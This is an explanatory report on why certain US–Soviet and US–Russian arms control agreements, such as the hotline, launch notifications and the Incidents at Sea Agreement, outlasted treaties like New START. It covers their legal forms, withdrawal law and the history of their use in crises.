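# Why some US–Soviet and US–Russian arms control agreements outlasted many presidents and others did not

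## How the United States and Russia make, keep and end arms agreements

Since 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union, and after 1991 the United States and Russia, have signed dozens of agreements meant to make war between them less likely. Some are limits agreements, which cap or ban weapons or activities. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Others are risk-reduction agreements, which cover communication, notification and conduct without limiting the size of forces. These include the 1963 hotline between the two capitals and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which sets rules for warships and military aircraft operating near each other.

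The hotline and the naval agreement have lasted through every change of president since they were set up. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. By then the United States had already left the treaties on missile defenses, intermediate-range missiles and observation flights.

The most formal agreements, the treaties that won a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, are no longer in force, while a few agreements that presidents approved on their own authority are still in use. The legal rules explain part of this difference.

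### Treaty, executive agreement, political commitment

In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states. From here on, this report uses the word in its American sense, meaning an agreement that two-thirds of the senators voting must approve before the president ratifies it (formally commits the country).

An executive agreement is just as binding on the United States internationally, but the president concludes it without that Senate vote. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress, sorts these agreements by the source of the president's authority: an ordinary act of Congress, an earlier treaty, or the president's own constitutional powers. He cites an estimate that they make up more than 90 percent of US international agreements. No court has ruled on which subjects need a treaty. State Department officials weigh eight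 factors when choosing between the two forms, including the risk to the nation as a whole, past practice, Congress's preference and how long the agreement should run. Arms control agreements customarily go to the Senate.

A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not legally binding. On November 19, 2026, for example, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a "peace declaration" in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the three agreed nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable. Putin remarked that the text would not force countries to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the line on nuclear war to a vow that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985. So a political commitment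 can last for decades, though governments can more easily keep repeating a statement that requires nothing of them.

Under a 1995 Russian statute, parliament ratifies an arms control treaty by passing a federal law and must pass another to withdraw from it. The president can suspend a treaty first and go to parliament afterwards. Parliament has seldom obstructed Putin, but it delayed START II, a 1993 treaty cutting long-range weapons, under Boris Yeltsin. The lower house, the Duma, approved it only in 2000, after Yeltsin had left office.

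### Why limits go to Congress and hotlines do not

In 1961 Congress created an arms control agency and, in the same act, limited how the United States could commit to military cuts. The rule is now section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). It prohibits any action under that or any other act that would oblige the country to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant manner, unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes further legislation.

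The qualifier about military significance dates only from 1994. When John F. Kennedy's negotiators set up the hotline, and when Richard Nixon's navy secretary signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the bar covered any reduction or limit, however small. Both presidents could still act alone, because a teleprinter link removes no missiles and a rule that one destroyer must keep clear of another does not change how many destroyers either navy has.

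An agreement that limits US arms needs a vote in Congress, but it need not be a treaty. Nixon's 1972 Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers, went through both houses as ordinary legislation. Mulligan describes it as a five-year stopgap while talks on a permanent deal went on. The Senate has never much liked this route, since it replaces a two-thirds vote in one chamber with simple majorities in two. When it approved the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and again with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties. The declaration records the Senate's view, but the statute still allows both routes. Justice Department lawyers have also concluded that Congress can authorize a president to make a new agreement that substantially changes US duties under an earlier treaty,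 including an arms control treaty.

The statute also doesn't cover political commitments, because it applies only to actions that would *obligate* the country, and a political commitment creates no legal obligation. A president can therefore promise to stay under a ceiling without asking anyone in Congress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) described the Trump administration as apparently open to keeping New START's limits for a time through such a promise.

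Congress still learns of most agreements that skip the Senate vote. Since 1972 the Case–Zablocki Act has required the State Department to send Congress the text of executive agreements, at first within 60 days of their taking effect. Amendments that took effect in September 2023 replaced this deadline with monthly reports, which must give the text of each agreement and the precise legal authority for it. The department must also publish most of the agreements within 120 days. The new rules are the first to cover non-binding documents that could significantly affect foreign policy, but Congress exempted those that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. An informal understanding between two navies can therefore fall outside the new rules.

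### Keeping an agreement, and ending it

Once an agreement is in force, much depends on verification and on a consultative body. The parties verify compliance through satellites, data exchanges and inspections of each other's bases. New START allowed eighteen inspections a year, and its negotiators even specified how many rolls of adhesive tape an inspector could carry. A consultative body is a standing commission or regular meeting where the parties raise complaints and adjust the rules. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team on New START, told the Council on Foreign Relations that all the nuclear arms control treaties have had one. She thinks disagreements over technical details are bound to come up, however carefully the drafters write.

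Agreements can end in several ways. Some expire because the parties do not extend them or the text allows no further extension. The parties may also replace an agreement with a newer one, as New START replaced the Moscow Treaty of 2002. Other agreements never enter into force because, after leaders sign, one legislature rejects the agreement, does not act on it, or attaches conditions that the other side will not accept. A signature still has some effect. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose until it has made clear that it will not join.

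The best-known treaties ended when a party withdrew. The usual withdrawal clause lets a party leave after notice, often six months, with a statement that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The departing government alone judges whether they have, so in practice it only has to send a letter. The Incidents at Sea Agreement has lasted even though it is, if anything, easier to quit, because either government can leave on six months' notice without giving a reason.

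The rules on suspension are less clear. A party that suspends an agreement stops carrying out its duties while the agreement formally stays in force, as Russia did with New START in 2023. Some treaties contain no rule on suspension, so the parties argue from the Vienna Convention's article on material breach. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal ground or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If a treaty has only two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to suspend or end it, in whole or in part. If it has more, an aggrieved state acting alone can at most suspend it, and ending it altogether requires the agreement of every party except the one in breach.

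To end a treaty over a breach, the injured side has to invoke the breach, notify the other side and normally wait three months. The United States never ratified the Convention. Mulligan reports that American courts and the executive branch generally treat it as a statement of customary law on many points, but he also cites testimony by a former official, Stephen Rademaker, that the Senate disagrees in important respects. No tribunal has regular jurisdiction over these disputes, so each government decides for itself whether the other has cheated and whether the cheating was serious enough to justify ending the treaty.

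### Why a president can leave a treaty alone

The Constitution sets out how the United States joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. Through most of the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress treated leaving as a shared decision. In 1899, William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without asking Congress. Franklin Roosevelt often acted without Congress in this way, and the practice became normal over the twentieth century.

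The one case to reach the Supreme Court began when Jimmy Carter decided to end the 1954 defense treaty with Taiwan as he recognized the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge held that Carter could not act alone, but the appeals court reversed. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the justices threw out the appeals ruling without hearing argument and ordered the case dismissed.

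The justices who voted to dismiss the case did not agree on why. Four of them, in an opinion by William Rehnquist, thought it raised a political question that courts should not decide, since the Constitution sets no standard for ending treaties and different treaties might call for different procedures. Lewis Powell voted for dismissal on a narrower ground, that Congress as a body had not acted and so there was no real dispute to settle. He wrote that the Court would have had a duty to decide if Congress had formally challenged Carter. Thurgood Marshall concurred without explanation. Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted a full hearing. Only William Brennan addressed the merits. He would have upheld Carter's action because presidents alone recognize foreign governments, a reason that would not apply to a president leaving an arms treaty.

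A majority of the justices never held that presidents may withdraw from treaties on their own, but Carter's decision stood. Later judges relied on Rehnquist's opinion, including the one who dismissed a challenge to George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In a paper on the power to end treaties, Wachtel found virtually no controlling precedent on the merits.

Congress and the executive have since hardened their positions. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes a 2020 Justice Department opinion, written when Trump left the Open Skies Treaty without giving Congress the notice that a statute required. The opinion went beyond earlier claims by asserting that the president alone has the power to withdraw from treaties and that Congress cannot restrict it. Congress responded in 2023 with a law forbidding a president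 to leave NATO without the Senate's approval or an act of Congress, apparently the first such ban for any treaty. Under Powell's reasoning, a court might have to rule if a president broke that law and someone had standing to sue. Congress has never given an arms control treaty the same protection.

Joining a treaty takes 67 votes if every senator votes, but in practice presidents have withdrawn from treaties by themselves. A president can also end an executive agreement made on his own authority. The Senate's vote may make leaving a treaty politically harder, but it has not legally prevented a president from doing so. The hotline lasted for reasons other than its legal form.

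### Three measures of durability

Durability here means how long an agreement lasts, measured separately by whether it is legally in force, whether the parties meet their obligations under it, and whether they use it in a crisis.

An agreement can stay in force for decades and still fail when it is needed. For example, the air forces of two rival states might agree, with no end date, to test a telephone line every Monday and to use it whenever a plane strays over the border. For thirty years, neither government gives notice to withdraw, and duty officers test the line every Monday. Then one side shoots down the other's transport plane, and for two days nobody answers a general's calls. A lawyer would still call the agreement sound, and so would an auditor who checked the Monday logbooks.

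New START remained law for years after inspections, a central duty under the treaty, stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Some critics called it a "zombie." According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), no legally binding limits remained after the treaty expired, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said a week later that Moscow would respect the old ceilings as long as Washington did.

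The table gives the legal fate of the main agreements. All three American withdrawals came under George W. Bush or Trump.

| Agreement | Signed | Legal form | Term | Fate | US president at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1963 | Executive agreement | No end date | In force | – |
| Incidents at Sea | 1972 | Executive agreement | Three years, renewing automatically | In force | – |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Treaty | Unlimited | US withdrew, 2002 | George W. Bush |
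| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Executive agreement approved by act of Congress | Five years | Expired, 1977 | Carter |
| SALT II | 1979 | Treaty, unratified | To the end of 1985 | Never in force; US dropped its informal observance, 1986 | Reagan |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | Treaty | Unlimited | US withdrew, 2019 | Trump |
| Missile launch notifications | 1988 | Executive agreement | No end date | In force | – |
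| START I | 1991 | Treaty | 15 years | Expired, 2009 | Obama |
| Open Skies | 1992 | Treaty, many parties | Unlimited | US withdrew, 2020; Russia, 2021; in force among the rest | Trump (US exit); Biden (Russian exit) |
| START II | 1993 | Treaty | Tied to START I | Never in force; Russia renounced it, 2002 | George W. Bush |
| Uranium purchase | 1993 | Executive agreement | 20 years | Completed, 2013 | Obama |
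| Plutonium disposal | 2000 | Executive agreement | No end date | Russia suspended it, 2016, and denounced it, 2025 | Obama (suspension); Trump (denunciation) |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | Treaty | To the end of 2012 | Replaced by New START, 2011 | Obama |
| New START | 2010 | Treaty | 10 years, plus one five-year extension | Expired, 2026 | Trump |

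## The 1963 hotline and the launch notifications

The hotline is the oldest and simplest agreement in the table. It grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev could not get letters to each other fast enough. Khrushchev's letter of October 26, which offered a way out, reached the US embassy in Moscow late in the afternoon. Staff had to translate it, encipher it and telegraph it in pieces, and the last piece arrived in Washington more than eleven hours after the Soviets had handed it over. The Soviet embassy in Washington was no faster. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later described giving coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. By the final weekend of the crisis, Khrushchev was broadcasting his letters on Radio Moscow, which got them to Kennedy sooner than the diplomats could.

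The idea of a direct line was older than the Cuban missile crisis. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, traces it to disarmament plans that the United States presented to the United Nations in September 1961 and to a conference of eighteen nations the following April. Moscow responded with its own version in July 1962. These plans for general disarmament had little prospect of agreement, and the line was one item among many. After the crisis, the two governments moved the subject into bilateral talks, and on June 20, 1963, they signed a memorandum that covered only the line. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow.

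The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, gives each government few duties. Each must set up the part of the link on its own territory, keep it working continuously, and promptly deliver any message from the other to its own head of government. Neither leader has to send messages or answer them. American negotiators had wanted to reserve the link for emergencies. A US working paper, quoted in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, gave the example of a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

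The hotline that opened on August 30, 1963, connected teleprinters in the Pentagon and Moscow, not the red telephones shown in films. *The Codebreakers*, David Kahn's history, in a passage quoted by the Danish peace archive Det danske Fredsakademi, describes a cable running through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The Americans wrote in English and the Russians in Russian, and translators at the receiving end worked from the original. Speech would have been quicker, but each leader would have had to rely on an interpreter's first attempt, with no text to check. Operators on the two sides took turns sending a test message every hour. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and encyclopedias, and the Russians sent Chekhov.

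In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits. Under FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, they kept the original circuits running until both sides were ready to drop them. In July 1984 they agreed to add fax machines so leaders could send maps and charts, according to Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link*. Talks on long-range missiles had broken off seven months earlier and had not resumed. The two sides updated the arrangements again in 1988, and since 2008 a computer link has carried the messages as email.

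### What leaders sent over it

Neither government publishes a log of the hotline's use, so most known cases come from participants' accounts or archival releases. The fullest record is from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages in six days. The State Department has published them.

Kosygin sent the first hotline message of the Six-Day War on the morning of June 5, 1967, hours after Israel bombed Egypt's airfields. The line still ended at the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recalled having to order the military to extend it to the White House. Kosygin wrote that the great powers should stop the fighting and asked Johnson to use his influence with Israel. Johnson replied that he too wanted the fighting to end quickly. The war continued, but each leader knew on its first day that the other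 at least professed to want a ceasefire.

The message of June 8 was more useful because it gave Moscow timely notice of why American planes were in the air, which Moscow might otherwise have had to guess. Israeli planes and torpedo boats had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Sinai coast, killing 34 of its crew. A US carrier launched aircraft toward the scene, which was close to Egypt, a Soviet ally, in a sea with many Soviet warships. Johnson told Kosygin that the planes were going only to investigate and asked him to inform the others concerned. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

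Two days later Kosygin used the same line to warn that if Israeli troops advancing into Syria did not stop within hours, Moscow would take the necessary steps, including military ones. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, who was in Washington at the time, checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". Johnson turned the Sixth Fleet toward Syria, where he knew the Soviet navy would see it, and sent a calm reply saying that a ceasefire was close. The ceasefire took hold that day. The fleet's movement and pressure on Israel probably did as much as the teleprinter to end the crisis, though the written text at least left Johnson's advisers in no doubt about what Kosygin had said.

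The hotline played a smaller part in the October 1973 war. On October 23 Leonid Brezhnev used it to complain to Richard Nixon that Israel was breaking a ceasefire, and Nixon replied that he would press the Israelis. The next night Brezhnev sent a more dangerous message, suggesting that he might send Soviet troops to Egypt unilaterally. He didn't use the hotline for it. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, read it by telephone to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. Washington put its forces worldwide on a higher alert, DEFCON 3, and replied through the Soviet embassy. The reply didn't explain the alert, because Kissinger wanted Moscow to worry.

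Jimmy Carter used the hotline in December 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops, and the war went on for nine years. The hotline has helped when a leader wanted to correct a possible mistake, but it has been only another way to send messages when the two sides understood each other well and disagreed.

### Routine warnings

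Leaders use the hotline once a crisis has begun. Under a second group of agreements, officials send routine warnings so that an accident or a missile test does not start a crisis.

The 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war came out of the talks on limiting long-range weapons. According to Alberque and colleagues, the Soviets wanted safeguards against unauthorized launches, joint action if a third country attacked, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The Americans proposed that each side notify the other of dangerous events. The agreement, signed on September 30, the same day as the agreement to upgrade the hotline with satellite links, mostly follows the American approach. Each side must immediately tell the other about any accidental or unauthorized incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation, and about unexplained objects or interference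 on its warning systems. It must also give advance notice of launches that will send missiles beyond its own territory toward the other side.

That last requirement left out most tests. A Soviet missile fired from northern Russia to the Kamchatka peninsula never left Soviet territory, and an American one fired southwest from California did not head toward Russia. In November 1982 Ronald Reagan proposed advance notice of all test launches, whatever their direction. Moscow would not consider such measures apart from a full arms treaty, and the talks collapsed a year later.

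Meanwhile, a group in Congress led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed crisis control centers in the two capitals. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to study the idea at Geneva in 1985, and in September 1987 their governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers' staff pass on notifications and do not negotiate. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defense Ministry. According to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*, the US center began work on April 1, 1988, with one link to Moscow, and later served thirteen agreements.

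By mid-May 1988, both sides had written nearly identical rules on launch notices into the draft of START I, the treaty on long-range weapons they were still negotiating. George Shultz, the secretary of state, then proposed making those rules a separate agreement. He and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, signed it in Moscow on May 31. The White House called it a practical step against misinterpretation, miscalculation or accident (Reagan Library, 1988). The agreement has six short articles and no end date, and either country can leave on twelve months' notice.

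The 1988 launch rules outlasted START I because negotiators had split them off from the START talks. START I, finished three years later, required extra details about each test, including the type of missile, and access to telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight. Those requirements lapsed when the treaty expired in December 2009, but the 1988 notices continued. So did a 1989 agreement, also split off from the talks, to give notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise each year.

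### One notification from start to finish

In most years, the US Air Force fires an unarmed Minuteman III missile several times from California to the test range at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific.

1. At least 24 hours ahead, the center in Washington sends the Russian center a notice with the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. The Air Force marks the impact area by coordinates, giving either the corners of a zone or the center and radius of a circle, and decides for itself how large to draw it. For a submarine launch the sender gives only a general stretch of ocean, since a precise point would reveal where the submarine was.
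2. The notice arrives at the Defense Ministry in Moscow, which also runs the radars and satellites that will detect the launch. Separately, US authorities publish the usual warnings to pilots and ships. These close off patches of sea and sky but need not say that a missile is the reason.
3. The notice stays valid for four days. If bad weather delays the test by two days, or the Air Force cancels it, Washington need send nothing more. A longer delay requires a new notice.
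4. The missile flies, and Russian crews can check the track on their screens against the areas in the notice. Under the 1988 agreement nobody has to report afterwards on what happened.

A launch notice does not prove that the missile is unarmed. Its value depends on a long record of true notices and on the warning crews receiving it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia's foreign ministry that it was about to launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the radar crews, who mistook the rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine.

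*Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer 2023) describes the American end as a room on the State Department's fifth floor, where a handful of officers work around the clock and messages from Moscow arrive every two hours. The lines run by satellite and undersea cable, and the center has two backup sites. On September 11, 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the normal military channels. Washington was moving to DEFCON 3, as it had in October 1973, but this time it used the center to tell the Russians about the alert and that it was "not directed at Russia." In October 2016 the Obama administration used the centers' channel for cyber incidents to warn Moscow against interfering in the US election.

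Russia used the centers to warn of an actual attack in November 2024, when it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the warning went to Washington thirty minutes before the launch. Moscow probably didn't have to give notice, since the 1988 agreement covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. But it had an obvious reason to do so, because American satellites would detect a large missile that could carry nuclear warheads rising from southern Russia, and officials in Washington would have minutes to decide what it was.

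### The data center that never opened

After the Norwegian rocket incident, Washington and Moscow tried to go beyond exchanging notices. In September 1998 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in principle to share what their warning systems detected. Over the New Year of 2000, Russian and American officers watched together in Colorado for false alarms caused by the Year 2000 computer bug. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) reported that a permanent center near Moscow would build on that experiment. Clinton and Vladimir Putin set out the plan for this Joint Data Exchange Center in a memorandum at their Moscow summit on June 4, 2000.

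Sixteen Americans and nineteen Russians were to work together around the clock in a renovated kindergarten, with 62 more Russians in support. They would start with data on the two countries' long-range launches, then add shorter-range missiles and launches by other countries. A second memorandum, signed that December, would have greatly expanded the 1988 rules by requiring notice before and after the launch of every space rocket and of every ballistic missile that flew farther than 500 kilometers and rose higher than 500 kilometers.

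For several years the obstacles were financial. Admiral James Ellis, then commander of US Strategic Command, blamed cost-sharing and liability, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*. Washington and Moscow could not agree on whether American organizations working in Russia should pay Russian taxes, or on who would pay if something went wrong. Alberque and colleagues also fault George W. Bush's administration, which they say put missile defense ahead of risk-reduction measures.

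In the fall of 2006 the two governments settled the tax and liability questions for another joint project, and US officials hoped to use the same solution for the center. Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* (2007) then reported that, according to two Russian officials, the center's fate depended on an American plan to put ten missile interceptors in Poland. The Russians did not want to reveal technical information about their warning systems to a country building defenses that might stop Russian missiles. American officials, who still supported the center, were surprised by the objection. Talks continued under Obama until the dispute over Russia's violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended them.

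Missile defense looks like the deeper cause, since the joint center stayed shut even after the tax problem had a ready solution. But the tax problem came from the center's design. The center put Americans in a Russian building and needed a steady flow of data from the sensors that each side would rely on in a war. With the hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, each country's staff works on its own soil and decides what to send. The joint center would have required more trust than sending a notice does, and it would have been most useful when trust was low.

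### What still works in 2026

The channels were tested hardest after February 21, 2023, when Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. The foreign ministry said the same day that Russia would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. On March 29 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that all exchanges under New START had stopped, including warnings of missile tests. He reversed himself on the warnings the next day, according to AP's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023). Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023) reported that Washington soon stopped sending some New START notifications, but the dispute did not involve the 1988 agreement.

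Traffic still dropped sharply. Before March 2023 the American center had received more than a thousand messages a year from Russia, most of them under New START. Officials told Hammer that the total would probably fall below a tenth of its 2019 level. Russia kept its center staffed, and the two centers stayed in daily contact, though they mostly had little to report.

The 1988 agreement stayed in force when New START expired in February 2026. In April 2025 the State Department had described it and the 1989 exercise agreement as in force "independent of New START." Writing in May 2026, Alberque and colleagues inferred that both sides were still complying because neither had accused the other of stopping. That is weak evidence, since the notices are confidential, but Russia addressed the question publicly in August. On August 11, 41 countries, including the United States, called for at least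 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches in the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Foreign Ministry. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unsound and confused. According to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), the ministry added that the appeal was not aimed at Russia, because Russia already gives such notices to the United States on a mutual basis.

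The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on November 19, reports that Russian officials have restated their commitment to launch notification and "nuclear crisis communication." It also describes a bill, H.R. 8086, that would establish the American center in law. For now, the center depends on the 1987 agreement and the State Department's decisions about its own offices.

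The hotline is harder to assess, because neither government says much about it. The hotline agreement remains in force, and nothing suggests that either side has stopped maintaining its end. It is less clear whether the line is used in crises. On November 20, 2024, the day before the Oreshnik strike, Peskov said that the secure line between the two presidents was not then in use. When Trump and Putin want to talk, their aides arrange an ordinary call. In October 2026, the Kremlin said that it could set one up quickly if Washington asked, according to RT's *В Кремле заверили, что разговор Путина и Трампа быстро согласуют* (2026).

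### Did the hotline last because it asks so little?

One explanation for most of this history is that the agreements that lasted demanded little. The hotline limits no weapons, reveals no secrets and obliges no one to pick up a message, so no president has had a reason to end it. This explanation fits the events of 2023, when Moscow dropped the New START notifications, which showed Washington where Russian missiles and bombers were, but kept the launch notices, which reveal much less. It also fits the joint data center, which demanded far more and never opened.

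The launch notices have a disadvantage, though, because a rival learns a day ahead when and where to send ships and aircraft to watch a missile test. China has declined to sign a similar agreement with the United States, and Alberque and colleagues report that it cites operational security and the risk of intelligence gathering. Russia has accepted this disadvantage for decades, including during its war in Ukraine, while the United States was arming Ukrainian forces.

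Agreements that require little of their parties don't always survive either. In June 2017 Russia suspended an understanding meant to keep Russian and US aircraft from colliding over Syria, although both countries soon resumed using it. In 2021 the two militaries stopped contacts between senior commanders in Europe, and they restored them only in February 2026. India and Pakistan have had a military hotline since about 1971, but their leaders have often ignored or suspended other lines during crises. When India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it did not use its hotlines to tell Pakistan, and it acknowledged the launch at a press conference two days later.

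The best comparison for the 1988 agreement is the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 political commitment under which states notify one another of missile and space launches. The notices are much like those under the 1988 agreement, and Russia began sending them in 2004. The United States withheld its own notices while it waited for the joint data center and the wider notification system meant to accompany it. Russia stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that Washington was not complying. Both countries were also sending notices under the 1988 agreement, and Russia's continued without a reported break.

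## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The hotline and the launch notices help officials explain what their forces are doing. In the 1960s, a captain or pilot at sea could start a crisis before officials in either capital knew about it. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement to make that less likely.

The early clashes were mostly in the air. In the 1950s American planes flew near, and sometimes inside, Soviet territory to find radars, and Soviet fighters attacked them. More than a hundred airmen died, according to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea*, a history by David Winkler. Satellites later took over much of this work. But the Soviet Union was building a navy that could follow the American fleet around the world. It started with spy ships disguised as trawlers, which cut in close to American carriers to watch their planes. The trawlers were unarmed, so a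 collision with one was unlikely to lead to shooting. Soviet warships later took the same risks.

In May 1967 Soviet warships scraped the US destroyer *Walker* twice in two days in the Sea of Japan, while it was keeping them away from the carrier *Hornet*. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed while attempting another, killing its whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes nearly a decade of such encounters, including mock attacks on American ships. A captain has only moments to judge whether such an attack is real.

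Washington proposed talks in the spring of 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. McKinney suggests that Soviet leaders had come to fear that their own young and inexperienced officers might start a showdown. Richard Nixon's planned visit to Moscow then gave the negotiators a deadline. Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, and Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits their speed to a practical agenda and a lack of political attention. On May 25, 1972, Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow, and it took effect the same day.

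### What the rules require

Ships operating near each other must follow the international rules for preventing collisions and stay well clear. A ship near the other navy's formation may not maneuver in a way that hinders it, and formations may not maneuver in busy shipping lanes. A ship may still follow and watch the other side's ships, as both navies wanted, but only from a distance that avoids "embarrassing or endangering" them.

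Ships may not simulate attacks, launch objects toward passing ships or shine lights on their bridges, which could blind the crew steering. Pilots must take the greatest care near the other side's ships, especially carriers launching or landing planes. They may not simulate attacks on ships or aircraft, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. Ships must use agreed international signals when they maneuver within sight of each other, and must signal when submarines are exercising nearby. Each navy must also give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. In May 1973 the two governments added a protocol banning simulated attacks on each other's non-military ships.

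The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The U.S. Navy refused, insisting on general rules of good seamanship, and the Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question, which they never settled. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Moss notes that a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining in 2016 that the agreement set no distances. Moss thinks fixed distances may now make sense for aircraft, since radar and GPS make them easy to measure. General rules leave more room for later disputes, but if the negotiators had insisted on distances in 1972, they might not have reached an agreement in time for the summit.

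The agreement also does not cover dangerous encounters in territorial waters or between submarines tracking each other underwater. American and Russian submarines collided off northern Russia in 1992 and again in 1993.

### How the navies kept it going

When an American captain reports a violation, the U.S. Navy sends the complaint to the Russian naval attaché in Washington. The Russian navy sends its complaints to the American attaché in Moscow. Delegations from the two navies meet at least once a year, taking turns as host, to review the past year's incidents. They meet in private, so an admiral can accept a complaint without embarrassing his government. According to McKinney, Winkler considers the attachés and yearly reviews essential to the agreement's durability.

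*Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the start of the first review, in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel told his American team not to brag or look for secrets, and to be ready to admit that the Russians might be right. The Soviet delegation's luggage had gone missing on the way, and Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, who led the delegation, demanded to know where it was. Weinel replied, falsely, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev took this for honesty and told people all week that he trusted Weinel completely. The meeting produced the 1973 protocol.

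The Soviet navy also had reasons to protect the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the American delegation, thought his counterparts valued it politically because it let them deal directly with the U.S. Navy and set them apart from the other Soviet services. Pedrozo makes the same point and sees it as a reason to refuse China a similar agreement, since the prestige could win the Chinese navy a larger budget. Each navy therefore had officers who would defend the agreement at home, whatever their politicians thought of the other side.

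The agreement also helps itself last by renewing automatically every three years unless one government gives notice, so no president has to sign or defend an extension. New START's one extension, by contrast, needed both presidents' agreement. The 1972 agreement renewed in May 2014, two months after Russia annexed Crimea, and in May 2023, in the second year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. In May 2026 it renewed for the eighteenth time.

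### The tests of 1973 to 1988

The agreement's first serious test came in the October 1973 war, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between the two navies and gives the agreement part of the credit. The captains avoided collisions, but the standoff was dangerous despite the agreement. Soviet ships practiced attacks on the American carriers, which seemed to conflict with the ban on simulated attacks signed the year before.

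In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the US landing ship *Harlan County* was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The US Navy counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft in eight days, and two more incidents followed. The Navy protested to the Soviet attaché, and senior officers considered postponing the agreement's yearly meeting, due in Moscow in May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes how a Defense Department lawyer, M.J. Cifrino, talked them out of it, and the Americans went to Moscow. Cifrino argued that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the meeting was where the Navy was supposed to raise violations.

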